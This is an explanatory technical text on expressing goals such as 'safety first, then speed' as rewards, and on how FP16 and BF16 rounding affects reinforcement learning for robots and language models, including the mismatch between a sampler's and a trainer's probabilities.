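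The third kind of goal concerns what an agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent need not return, so a reward for returning would not express this goal. For any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and penalise all the others. But no single reward works in every environment unless the instruction never depended on what was possible. The designer would therefore have to know the environment in advance, and reinforcement learning is meant for cases where nobody does.

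### Safety first, then speed

A lexicographic preference ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Under "safety first, then speed", the safer option always wins, however small the margin, and speed only breaks ties. This violates continuity. Suppose A is a fast, safe trip, B is a slow, safe trip and C is an accident. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B, but a safety-first designer prefers B to every gamble that includes a chance of C.

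If safety can take any value between 0 and 1, real numbers cannot represent a ranking that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties, even without gambles. The classic argument from mathematical economics starts by supposing that each combination of safety and speed had a score. At every safety level, the scores for "slow" and "fast" would mark the ends of an interval. The intervals for different levels could not overlap, because a safer option always ranks higher, so each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are too few fractions to give every safety level its own, because an infinite list can include every fraction but not every number between 0 and 1. So no such scores exist.

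A finite problem avoids this. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Collisions per hour | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.001 | 8 |
| Fast | 0.003 | 10 |

Let the reward be 1 for each delivery and −w for each collision. Policies that differ in safety differ by at least 0.001, and no two policies differ by more than 10 deliveries. Any w above 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 therefore gives the safer policy a higher total reward, and among equally safe policies the robot would still choose the one with more deliveries. The same argument works in any environment with finitely many states and actions, because it has finitely many deterministic policies and one of these is always optimal.

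No fixed weight ranks every policy correctly once the robot can mix policies. Suppose w is 1,000,000 and the robot drives fast 33.3 percent of the time and parks otherwise. This mixture has 0.000999 collisions and 3.33 deliveries per hour, so it is slightly safer than the careful policy. Yet it scores −995.67, below the careful policy's −992. A larger w would correct this case but would still misrank a mixture whose safety is even closer to the careful policy's. This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that lexicographic goals do not reduce to a single reward even in finite environments, although maximizing a reward with a large enough weight still yields the best policy.

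### A safety weight of one billion

Designers seldom know the smallest difference in safety between two policies, so they may give safety a huge weight. Suppose the robot receives 1,000,000,000 for each day without a collision, plus 1 for every delivery, and the program adds the two in FP32. FP32 numbers near 1,000,000,000 are 64 apart, so absorption removes any addition up to 32. A day with 5 deliveries and a day with 30 both get a stored reward of 1,000,000,000, and the agent would have no reason to make 30 deliveries instead of 5. With 40 deliveries, the stored reward is 1,000,000,064.

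A penalty for collisions works better than a bonus for avoiding them, because on a safe day the robot's reward then counts only its deliveries, which FP32 stores exactly. But the value estimates can still be large. In a state with a 1 percent chance of a collision, the estimate is near −10,000,000, where FP32 numbers are 1 apart and BF16 numbers are 65,536 apart. The robot can no longer compare routes by small differences in speed in these risky states. An agent that clips its rewards to between −1 and 1 loses the extra weight on collisions altogether.

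The weight therefore has a lower limit set by the task and an upper limit set by the number format. For the three policies above, any weight over 10,000 is large enough. When a single delivery is added to a number as large as the weight, it is not lost to rounding if the weight is below 16,777,216 in FP32 or below 256 in BF16. Weights between 10,000 and 16,777,216 are therefore suitable in FP32, but no weight is suitable in BF16. FP64 allows much larger weights, since neighbouring numbers are only about 0.00000012 apart even at one billion.

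### The Archimedean argument

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real numbers are the wrong kind of number for some goals. His argument starts from the Archimedean property, which implies that a sequence of real numbers rising by at least a fixed amount at every step eventually passes any given number.

Suppose that a surgical robot could make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the last, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means at least some fixed difference in reward, the penalties must eventually exceed any finite penalty for the patient's death. Alexander concludes that no real-valued reward measures this goal accurately. Since he expects an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be able to attempt such tasks, he also concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not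 lead to AGI.

He anticipates the objection that his everyday examples, surgery and the beauty of songs, may not have this structure. He therefore also offers the example of mathematical theories ranked by logical strength, where he can show that an endless series of theories, each stronger than the last, are all weaker than another theory. He answers the complaint that this example is contrived by arguing that a general intelligence should at least be able to attempt contrived tasks.

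Alexander uses an example with two buttons to answer the objection that a large finite reward could replace an infinite one. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing otherwise. If a designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the blue button is the better choice at first. After press 1,048,576, however, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more in that time, so the agent abandons the blue button when it should keep pressing it. Doubling the blue reward each time would prevent this, but Alexander objects that the designer would then be writing the solution into the reward, which is feasible only in environments simple enough to understand fully.

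The argument depends on the fixed margin r. Without it, an endless series of increasing real numbers can stay below a limit, as ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on stay below 1. Alexander points out that the differences between successive numbers in such a series eventually become smaller than measurement error. In computer arithmetic, the ninth number in this example already rounds to 1 in BF16, and the twenty-fifth does in FP32.

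His conclusion about AGI is less secure than his mathematics. A program that can distinguish only finitely many outcomes never encounters an endless series of them, and for any finite list of mistakes, some finite penalty for death is large enough to outweigh them all. An agent may also be able to attempt a task without having been trained on a reward that perfectly measures success. For example, a mathematician can study how strong different theories are without having learned from infinite rewards.

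Alexander suggests learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, or using number systems that include infinite quantities. In one of these systems, a reward might be 5/ε + 2, where ε is infinitely small, and the computer compares the 1/ε parts first. For a goal with two levels of priority, this is the same as storing two ordinary numbers and comparing the more important one first. Alexander shows that this system is still too limited for some of the tasks he considers. He thinks a larger system, the surreal numbers, is the most promising, but hesitates to call it practical.

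### Separate channels, constraints and ordered goals

Storing safety and speed as separate rewards avoids the billion-point weight and lets each reward use the full precision of its format. When rewards are normalised separately in language-model training, they are also kept apart at first, but then added together. If the rewards are never added, the designer needs another rule for choosing between policies.

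One rule sets a minimum return for each channel. In the two-room task, one channel could give a reward of 1 for pressing button 1 and the other a reward of 1 for pressing button 2. A threshold of γ/(1 − γ²) on both returns then accepts the two policies that use different buttons and rejects the other two. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that separate channels can characterise any set of deterministic policies in this way. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an agent that chose its buttons at random would also pass both thresholds here.

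More often, designers maximise one reward subject to a limit on another. If the delivery robot may average at most 0.002 collisions per hour, the careful policy is acceptable and the fast one is not. But if the robot spends half its time parked, driving fast for the other half gives 0.0015 collisions and 5 deliveries per hour, while driving carefully gives 4 deliveries. Fast driving is now both acceptable and better. Mixing each policy with the same third option, parking, has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use this kind of reversal to show that constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

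Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent on goals ranked by priority, such as safety before speed. The agent learns a separate action value for each goal. In every state, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest speed value. Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so without the tolerance, speed would hardly ever affect the choice.

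Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds the lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest difference between two action values. Designers can rarely check this condition. For any larger τ, the loss in the most important return is at most τ/(1 − γ) once learning has settled, which has the same form as the bounds for rounding errors. Skalse and colleagues also suggest that a program could create the tolerance by converting action values to a low-precision format, so that nearly equal values become ties. But this rounding would apply the tolerance unevenly. A format that stored only multiples of 0.1 would separate 0.149 from 0.151 but merge 0.151 with 0.249.

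Skalse and colleagues compared three versions of their method with three algorithms for constrained learning in simulated tasks, with ten runs each. On a cart that must balance a pole without leaving a safe zone, all three versions learned fairly safe behaviour, and one earned about as much reward as agents that ignored safety. In a grid with dangerous squares, that same version was the safest but never earned any reward, while the other two were about as safe as most rivals and earned the highest reward. In heavy traffic at a road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the agents with ordered objectives learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, though a designer who puts safety first might prefer an agent that stopped.

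Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods for ordered goals as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow, does not apply to these tasks. Some of the methods could also fail to reach the goal state.

The table below compares these rules on the delivery robot, assuming that it can also divide its time between policies.

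| Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Single reward, −100 per collision | Drives fast |
| Single reward, −2,000 per collision | Drives carefully |
| Single reward, −1,000,000,000 per collision | Stays parked |
| Most deliveries with at most 0.002 collisions per hour | Drives carefully half the time and fast half the time |
| Fewest collisions, then most deliveries | Stays parked |
| The same, choosing one policy with a tolerance of 0.001 collisions per hour | Drives carefully |

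### The case for a single number

A designer who asks for "safety first" probably doesn't want the robot to stay parked. Anyone who sends out a delivery robot accepts some risk in exchange for deliveries, which implies a rate of exchange between the two. A single reward can express that rate, and the table suggests that a moderate weight comes closer to the designer's intention than a strict ordering does. Finding the right weight is difficult, but constraints and tolerances also require the designer to choose a number.

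Many of the other counterexamples disappear when the state contains more information. In the two-room task, the state only needs to record which button the agent pressed last, and the reward can then be 1 whenever the agent presses the other one. Skalse and Abate describe a general way to do this, the reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed. A reward machine adds a small automaton to the reward function. The automaton moves between a few internal states as events occur, so the reward can depend on what has already happened.

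Adding memory to the state also lets rewards express risk aversion. Suppose the state includes the total score so far, and each reward is the increase in the square root of that total. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the square root of the final score. A certain 5 is worth 2.24, and an even chance of 11 or nothing is worth 1.66, so the agent takes the certain 5. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes the original states are unchanged.

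Bowling and colleagues discuss a case in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses another 0 or 1, and the designer penalises the variance of the total. If the penalty is large enough, the agent's best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. An agent that cannot remember the first number cannot do this, but adding that number to the state solves the problem.

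The richer state produces the correct best policy here but not the correct ranking of all policies. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance, and the agent always chooses 1 after a 0. A policy that never chooses 1 after a 1 scores 1, one that always does scores 0.75, and one that does so two thirds of the time scores 0.67. Any ordinary reward gives a mixture of two policies a score between theirs, so no reward, even one that depends on the entire history, can rank this mixture below both.

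A single number also cannot represent a goal when the designer has no complete ranking to express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the reward hypothesis with inspiring much of the field's progress, but points out that accepting it excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who cannot rank justice against mercy does not meet the completeness condition. More memory would not help, because any single reward would impose a ranking that the designer does not hold.

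For other goals, a richer state has practical drawbacks. Bowling and colleagues caution that a reward based on the whole history may require more memory than any real agent has. Such a reward can also require more digits of precision. When the total is 1,000,000 points, one more point raises its square root by 0.0005. A program that subtracts the two square roots gets 0.000488 in FP32, about 2 percent too low, and zero in BF16.

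## What goes wrong when the learner itself computes in 16 bits?

An agent can receive an exact reward and still learn badly if its training program computes in 16 bits. The program turns the reward into averages, probabilities and gradients before it updates the weights, and it may round at every step. Engineers accept the rounding to save memory and time.

### Errors that change the data

Rounding errors can be harder to correct in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. If rounding makes that network slightly worse at recognising cats, the next pass through the data includes the same cats with the same labels, which push the weights back. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data. If rounding makes a robot slightly less likely to turn left, the robot collects less data on what happens after a left turn,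 so it has less evidence to correct the error. Many agents also compute their training targets from their own value estimates, so an error in one estimate can enter the next target.

These errors may build up without any visible fault. *Structure-Aware Numerical Stabilization for Half-Precision Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, 2026) compares a standard agent converted directly to FP16 with an FP32 version. The FP16 agent did not immediately produce infinities or NaNs, but its scores and the size of its policy changes soon differed from those of the FP32 agent.

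### Soft actor-critic in FP16

In 2021, Bjorck and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to repair such an agent, using soft actor-critic (SAC) trained in FP16. SAC controls continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint. The actor network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve. The program draws a number from that curve and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1 to produce an action. The critic network estimates action values. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, so the program has to compute the log-probability of each action.

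On six simulated control tasks, plain FP16 always crashed. Three remedies from supervised learning also gave poor results: replacing NaNs with zero and infinities with the largest FP16 number, multiplying the loss by a large constant to keep small gradients from underflowing, and combining this scaling with FP32 weights.

They therefore made six changes to the calculation. Two concern Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by

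η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. FP16 can store a gradient of 0.0001, but its square, 0.00000001, underflows to zero. If v becomes zero, the program divides by ε alone and the step can be far too large. Bjorck and colleagues store √v instead and update it with a formula that avoids squaring small numbers directly:

√(a² + b²) = a · √(1 + (b/a)²), where a is the larger number

They also multiply the loss by a large constant. This scales m, √v and, in their version, ε by the same factor, so the step stays the same.

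Two more changes prevent errors in the log-probability. The formula for a bell curve contains (x − μ)²/σ². If x − μ and σ are both 0.0001, both squares underflow and the program computes 0/0, although the correct answer is 1. Dividing x − μ by σ before squaring avoids this. The squashing step adds a term log(1 + e⁻²ᵘ), where u is the number before squashing. At u = −6 the exponential is about 163,000, which is too large for FP16, although the logarithm is only 12.000006. For very negative u, the program therefore replaces the whole term with −2u.

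The last two changes use compensated summation, a method that William Kahan published in 1965. It keeps a second number, c, which records what rounding has added to or taken from the total s. For each new number x, the program computes

y = x − c

t = s + y, rounded to the format

c = (t − s) − y

and then replaces s with t. Suppose a weight of 1 in FP16 should grow by 0.0003 at each step. The next number up is 1.00098, so ordinary addition returns 1 every time. With compensation, the first step also leaves the weight at 1 but sets c to −0.0003. The second step adds 0.0006, which is more than half the spacing, so the weight rises to 1.00098 and c becomes 0.00038 to record that it rose too far. After ten steps the weight is 1.0029, close to the correct 1.003. Bjorck and colleagues use this for the critic's weights, for the size of the randomness bonus, and for a slow-moving copy of the critic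 that supplies the training targets.

The six changes do not alter the algorithm in exact arithmetic. With them, the FP16 learning curves, averaged over 15 runs per task, nearly matched the FP32 curves on all six tasks. FP16 also nearly matched FP32 on average when the agent learned from images. For image-based agents, memory use fell by almost half and updates ran 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast, with the largest speedup for the largest network. When the researchers simulated formats with fewer fraction bits, performance fell gradually at first and then collapsed at five bits.

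### Proximal policy optimisation in FP16

Wu found that these repairs helped only on some tasks when applied to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method for training both robots and language models. PPO collects a batch of experience with one policy and then updates the policy many times on that batch. To keep the new policy close to the old one, it computes a ratio for every action:

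ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

In Wu's experiments, the program stops pushing the ratio further once it rises above 1.2 for a good action or falls below 0.8 for a bad one. Wu found three places where FP16 disrupts this process.

One problem is in the averages that a whole batch shares. An error in one advantage affects one action, but an error in the standard deviation rescales every advantage in the batch. The program also computes the overall size of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components, and shrinks the gradient if this is too large. FP16 can store components of 300 and 400 and their combined size of 500, but their squares are too large. In a test with 24 sets of large gradients, computing the size directly in FP16 failed on every set. Dividing by the largest component first, as in 400 × √(0.75² + 1²) = 500, worked on all of them. Wu also computes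 the shared averages in FP32.

Cancellation affects the probability ratio, which programs usually compute by subtracting the two log-probabilities and taking the exponential of the result. Suppose the old policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's action was 3. If the mean moves to 0.0005, the log-probability rises from −5.4189 to −5.4174. FP16 rounds both to −5.4180, so the computed ratio is 1, as if the policy had not changed.

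Wu's method works with the changes in the policy's mean and standard deviation instead. Let z₀ be the action's distance from the old mean in standard deviations, Δz the change in that distance, and Δℓ the change in log σ. Then

Δlog π = −Δℓ − z₀Δz − ½(Δz)²

Here Δℓ is 0, z₀ is 3 and Δz is −0.0005, so the result is 0.0015, which FP16 stores accurately. When the standard deviation changes too, the program finds Δz from

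Δz = z₀t − q(1 + t), with t = e^(−Δℓ) − 1 and q = Δμ/σ₀

and computes t with a function that stays accurate near zero. On data from a simulated hopping robot, this reduced the average error in the log-ratio from 0.00107 to 0.000047. The program also compares the log-ratio with log 1.2 and log 0.8 directly, so rounding in the exponential cannot affect the decision to stop.

The remaining errors arise when Adam updates the weights. In plain FP16, 65 percent of the averages of squared gradients underflowed to zero, and the updates were up to 124 times as large as in FP32. Storing the square roots of these averages instead, as Bjorck and colleagues did, reduced these figures to 0.6 percent and 1.07 times. To save memory, Wu also keeps one such root per row of a weight matrix instead of one per weight.

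Even an accurate update is lost if it is smaller than half the gap between adjacent representable numbers near the weight. In FP16, a weight of 0.5 needs a step of about 0.00024 to change. Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, which in Wu's setup starts at 0.0003 and falls steadily to zero, so the weight would typically stop changing after the first fifth of training. Wu accumulates the lost updates in FP32, but only for the parameters that control how randomly the agent acts.

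Plain FP16 crashed in a test on one task with three runs per version. With only Adam and the weight updates repaired, the agent's average score over training was 293. Also repairing the shared averages raised it to 466, and then repairing the ratio raised it to 618.

### How good is the FP16 agent?

The main comparison covers six simulated robot tasks, with five runs of 512,000 steps for each method. It also includes two mixed-precision versions, which keep the weights and Adam's averages in FP32 and do much of the other arithmetic in FP16 or BF16. The table gives average scores over training, with standard deviations across runs.

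| Task | FP32 | Mixed BF16 | Wu's FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 832 ± 754 | 1,131 ± 595 | 1,085 ± 259 |
| Hopper | 1,684 ± 364 | 1,609 ± 440 | 1,667 ± 446 |
| Walker2d | 1,321 ± 616 | 1,012 ± 331 | 1,388 ± 444 |
| Humanoid | 367 ± 22 | 397 ± 23 | 448 ± 33 |
| Swimmer | 54.4 ± 20.2 | 52.9 ± 11.3 | 54.0 ± 15.3 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 7,506 ± 242 | 7,519 ± 270 | 7,929 ± 125 |

Wu ranked the four methods for every combination of task and run. The new method had the best average rank, 1.90, compared with 2.63 for each mixed version and 2.83 for FP32. It came first in 17 of 30 comparisons.

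The results support the claim that repaired FP16 can perform as well as FP32 on these tasks, but they are weak evidence that it learns better. After Wu put the scores on a common scale, the confidence intervals for the differences from FP32 and mixed BF16 both included zero. The FP16 agent beat FP32 in 20 of 30 pairs, and a fair coin gives at least 20 heads in 30 tosses about 5 percent of the time. The FP32 agent also used standard Adam, which keeps a separate average for every weight, so the gains on Humanoid and the pendulum might come from the FP16 agent's shared averages. Testing an FP32 agent with the same sharing would show whether they do. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the scores provide little evidence about large models.

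The savings in time and memory are clearer. 16-bit updates ran 1.16 to 2.03 times as fast as FP32 updates for eight of the nine combinations of network and batch size, and equally fast for the ninth. The memory for Adam's averages fell by 72 to 75 percent, and peak GPU memory fell by up to 44.5 percent. For the widest network, mixed precision was 3 to 5 percent faster than Wu's method but used 80 percent more memory.

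When Wu stored the weights, gradients and averages in BF16 instead, the agent kept only 11 to 80 percent of its FP16 score, depending on the task. Overflow is an unlikely cause because BF16 has a far larger range than FP16. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a typical step is too small to change any BF16 weight above 0.125, so the update is lost. Mixed BF16, which keeps its weights in FP32, did about as well as full FP32, which also suggests that the problem comes from storing the numbers in BF16. Wu considers lost updates a plausible explanation but notes that confirming it would require measuring individual updates.

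### Too few bits and too many

With a fixed number of bits, finer spacing between representable numbers lowers the largest number that can be represented. In *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits*, Hannun, Knott and colleagues (2019) measured both sides of this trade-off in a bandit that several parties train together without revealing their data to each other. The bandit takes an image of a handwritten digit, picks one of the ten digits, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

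The privacy method works on 64-bit integers, so the program multiplies each number by 2ᴸ and rounds the result to a whole number. In this fixed-point format, neighboring values are always 2⁻ᴸ apart. The average reward was highest at L = 20 and dropped sharply below L = 18 and above L = 22.

Below 18 bits, rounding made the learning calculation unstable. The program repeatedly updates the inverse of a matrix, and cancellation errors can accumulate until the matrix no longer has the properties the method requires.

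Above 22 bits, the errors came from wrap-around. To hide a number, the program splits it into random integers, one per party, whose sum gives the number after wrapping around at 2⁶⁴. After every multiplication the result is 2ᴸ times too large, so each party divides its own part by 2ᴸ. This gives a wildly wrong answer if the program miscounts how often the sum has wrapped, and Hannun and colleagues leave out part of the count because it is difficult to compute. For a product xy, the probability of an error is

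2²ᴸ · xy / 2⁶⁴

For a product of 1, that is about one in 17 million at 20 bits and one in 66,000 at 24 bits. A run involves hundreds of millions of multiplications, so even rare errors matter. The rewards of 0 and 1 were exact at every setting, so the drops came entirely from the learner's arithmetic.

### Swallowed updates in language models

Language models usually store their weights in BF16, and reinforcement learning changes those weights in very small steps. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that BF16 always loses an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights loses updates of up to 1/256. An update of 0.00001 therefore cannot change any weight above about 0.004. In one of the study's models, 88 percent of the weights in the part that produces the robot's actions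 are above that size.

The loss is permanent only if the program doesn't keep a more precise copy of the weights. Many programs keep an FP32 copy, add the updates to it, and convert it to BF16 whenever they run the model. At a typical learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 needs about 61 full-sized steps in the same direction before its BF16 version changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) confirms that nearly all weights receive a gradient in such training, although few BF16 values change.

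*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that in a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the BF16 weights changed at each step. The model that generated the answers therefore lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the FP32 copy. This lag is one source of training–inference mismatch.

A complete training run may change the weights very little. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning moved each weight by about one BF16 step in versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Yet training on mathematics raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME competition problems from 10.0 to 43.3 percent. When Yang and colleagues merged the mathematics version with one trained on programming, the combined changes were no longer whole BF16 steps. Rounding the merged weights to BF16 turned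 the overall change about 16 degrees away from its intended direction, so they stored the merged model in FP32.

### Why so many weights stay the same

Before researchers traced these updates lost to rounding, reinforcement learning appeared to need only a small part of a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly trains on answers close to those the model already gives, so little needs to change. An explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model had little effect on the share of unchanged weights.

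They also retrained two models from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models performed at least as well as the originals, and more than 90 percent of their weights matched. All of the weights matched within a tolerance of 0.0001, but this test is loose because one BF16 step is smaller than 0.0001 for every weight below about 0.016 in magnitude. If training moved most weights by a single step, the test would count many changed weights as unchanged.

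The main count used a tolerance of 0.00001, which can also hide changes. A weight of 0.0001 could grow by 10 percent, or about 20 BF16 steps, and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its BF16 value was identical. Under this stricter count, on a partly different set of models, reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did (36 to 92 percent, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent).

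Zhu and colleagues argue that the unchanged weights did receive updates, but ones too small to show in BF16. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite other work in which it mostly disappeared with FP32 storage. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that most weights receive no gradient, but they fit Mukherjee and colleagues' view that the model has little to change, which would also keep the updates small.

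Zhu and colleagues point out that rounding cannot fully explain why weights stay unchanged, because the training software accumulates updates in FP32. If a weight near 0.02 received updates of 0.000001 in the same direction for 1,000 steps, it would move by about eight BF16 increments. If the updates changed sign at random, it would typically end only 0.00003 from its starting point, and its BF16 value would usually stay the same. The unchanged weights are therefore probably those whose updates were very small or largely cancelled out.

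Zhu and colleagues add that a trained network steers updates towards particular weights. They compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 percent, against 37 to 47 percent expected by chance, and the changes formed stripes along rows and columns. The 16-bit format may cause part of this overlap. The values it can represent are closer together near zero, so small weights change more easily, and all five runs began with the same small weights.

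### Making small updates count

Updates lost to rounding seem to affect the speed of learning more than its final result. In the work that Zhu and colleagues cite, storing weights in FP32 removed most of the sparsity but did not improve performance. But *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that models learned more slowly in BF16 than in FP16 at the same learning rate, even with an FP32 copy of the weights. Raising the learning rate closed the gap but moved the model further from its starting point.

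Stochastic rounding when converting the FP32 weights to BF16 closed the gap with less movement. A small update then changes a few of the BF16 weights immediately instead of changing none for many steps. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* recommends either stochastic rounding or carrying each rounding error over to the next conversion, as in compensated summation.

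## Why can language-model training fail when sampling and training round differently?

Reinforcement learning for language models usually runs the model in two programs. One is built to sample answers quickly, and the other recomputes the probability of each answer and updates the weights. Both load the same weights, but they round in different places, so they give the same answer slightly different probabilities. In some training runs this difference grows, and the model's accuracy collapses after improving steadily.

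### Two programs, one set of weights

A sampling program such as vLLM works on many answers at once, but writes each one token by token because each token depends on those before it. The training program, often built on the Hugging Face Transformers library, already has the finished answer, so it processes all the tokens in parallel and keeps the intermediate results needed for the gradient. In exact arithmetic, the two programs would give each token the same probability.

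In BF16, the sampler and the trainer can compute different probabilities just because they add the same numbers in a different order, which changes which small numbers are rounded away when added to much larger ones. The order can depend on how many answers the sampler is generating at once, so the same prompt can get different probabilities on a busy machine than on an idle one.

The programs may also round at different points. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) call this a rounding-location mismatch in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*. Suppose one operation gives 10.04 and the next subtracts 10. A program that stores the first result in BF16 gets 10.0625 and then 0.0625. A program that fuses the two operations can keep 10.04 in FP32 and end with about 0.04. Both programs store their final result in BF16, and an engineer would describe both as running "in BF16".

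Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured such differences on 500 questions with an open model of 7 billion weights. Switching from Hugging Face to vLLM, both in BF16, changed the first token's probabilities slightly more than switching from FP32 to BF16 within Hugging Face. The switch to vLLM changed the most likely token on 1 percent of the prompts, as did increasing the batch size alone from 1 to 50 prompts. In most of the 16-bit set-ups, the top token differed from the FP32 one only where the two leading tokens had been nearly tied, which is the language-model equivalent of a small action gap.

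### Credit for another policy's answers

Let μ be the sampler's policy and π the trainer's. To improve π, the update should weight each possible answer y by its probability under π:

g = Σ π(y) · A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The answers come from μ, however, so on average the program computes

ĝ = Σ μ(y) · A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The difference between the two is a bias, because the update credits π with rewards that μ earned.

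For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, to which the trainer gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two are right and earn 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, and the correct gradient on those scores is 0.08 for each right answer and −0.16 for the wrong one. If the sampler instead produces the first answer with probability 0.44 and the second with 0.36, their gradients become 0.088 and 0.072, so training favours the first answer over the second even though both earn the same reward.

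Wu and Xu prove a limit on this bias. If no advantage is larger than A_max in size and no gradient of a log-probability is longer than G, the bias is at most

A_max · G · Σ |μ(y) − π(y)|

The measured bias was about a tenth of this limit, at 3.1 to 3.4 percent of the gradient's length for ordinary BF16 samplers and 0.4 percent for FP16. The measurements covered only the first token of each answer, used made-up advantages, and did not involve training a model. A 3 percent bias is small compared with the random noise in a typical gradient, but if it keeps pointing the same way, it won't average out over many steps as the noise does.

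Rounding differences also cause a problem after training. Training looks for the weights that are best for π, but users normally get their answers from a sampling program, which uses μ. The best weights for π need not be the best for μ, so the problem would remain even if every gradient were unbiased. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap.

### From one token to a whole answer

The difference on a single token is usually tiny, but an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-probability differences add up. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a paper on open training software of the same name, reports that for a model with 4 billion weights, the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities differed by 0.0122 per token in BF16 and by 0.0016 in FP16.

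If the per-token differences in log-probability have random signs, their sum over 1,000 tokens is typically √1,000, or about 32, times as large as one of them. This sum is 0.39 in BF16 and 0.05 in FP16, so the sampling and training programs' probabilities for the whole answer typically differ by a factor of e^0.39, or 1.47, in BF16 and 1.05 in FP16. If all the differences had the same sign, the BF16 factor would be about 200,000.

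The factor of 1.47 is a low estimate because it assumes rounding affects all tokens equally, and a few large differences would raise the typical sum. Ke and colleagues report the KL divergence per token, which for small differences is about half the mean squared difference in log-probability. Their figures for three models in BF16 imply typical factors between 2.4 and 3.4 over 1,000 tokens.

Shorter answers are less affected. *ScaleRLT* (2026) studied models that pass data through the same layers repeatedly, using 512-token answers. With a BF16 trainer, the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities differed by a median of 0.16 per answer and by at most 2.7. Only 0.02 percent of tokens had probability ratios outside the range PPO-style training allows, so the mismatch hardly changed the update.

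This clipping range gives only limited protection against the mismatch. Ke and colleagues, for example, use a version of GRPO that divides the trainer's new probability by the trainer's own earlier one. This ratio starts at exactly 1 however much the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's, so the mismatch does not trigger clipping. Some programs divide by the sampler's probability instead. In Wu and Xu's measurements, about 12 percent of tokens sampled in BF16 would then start more than 0.05 away from 1, a quarter of the usual range of 0.2, before the weights had changed.

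### Importance weights

Statistics has a standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. The program multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight:

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

In the example with three answers, the weights are 0.91 for the first and 1.11 for the second, and both gradients return to 0.08.

The corrected gradient is right on average, but a few answers with large weights can dominate it. If the log of the weight is normally distributed with standard deviation s, a batch of n weighted answers carries about as much information as n·e^(−s²) unweighted ones. Using the Relax figures, e^(−s²) is 86 percent for 1,000-token answers in BF16 and 23 percent for 10,000-token answers. In FP16, it is 97 percent for 10,000-token answers.

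Designers therefore limit the weights. Truncated importance sampling lowers any weight above a threshold C to C, while masked importance sampling discards any answer whose weight is above C. With C = 3, an answer with a weight of 5 counts three times under truncation and not at all under masking. Both methods reduce noise but add some bias.

A program can also weight each token separately. Single-token ratios stay close to 1, so they add little noise. In Wu and Xu's test, weights limited to between 0.9 and 1.1 reduced the bias of one BF16 sampler from 3.1 to 0.6 percent. But a token's ratio doesn't account for how likely the sampler was to write the earlier tokens, so some bias remains in a long answer.

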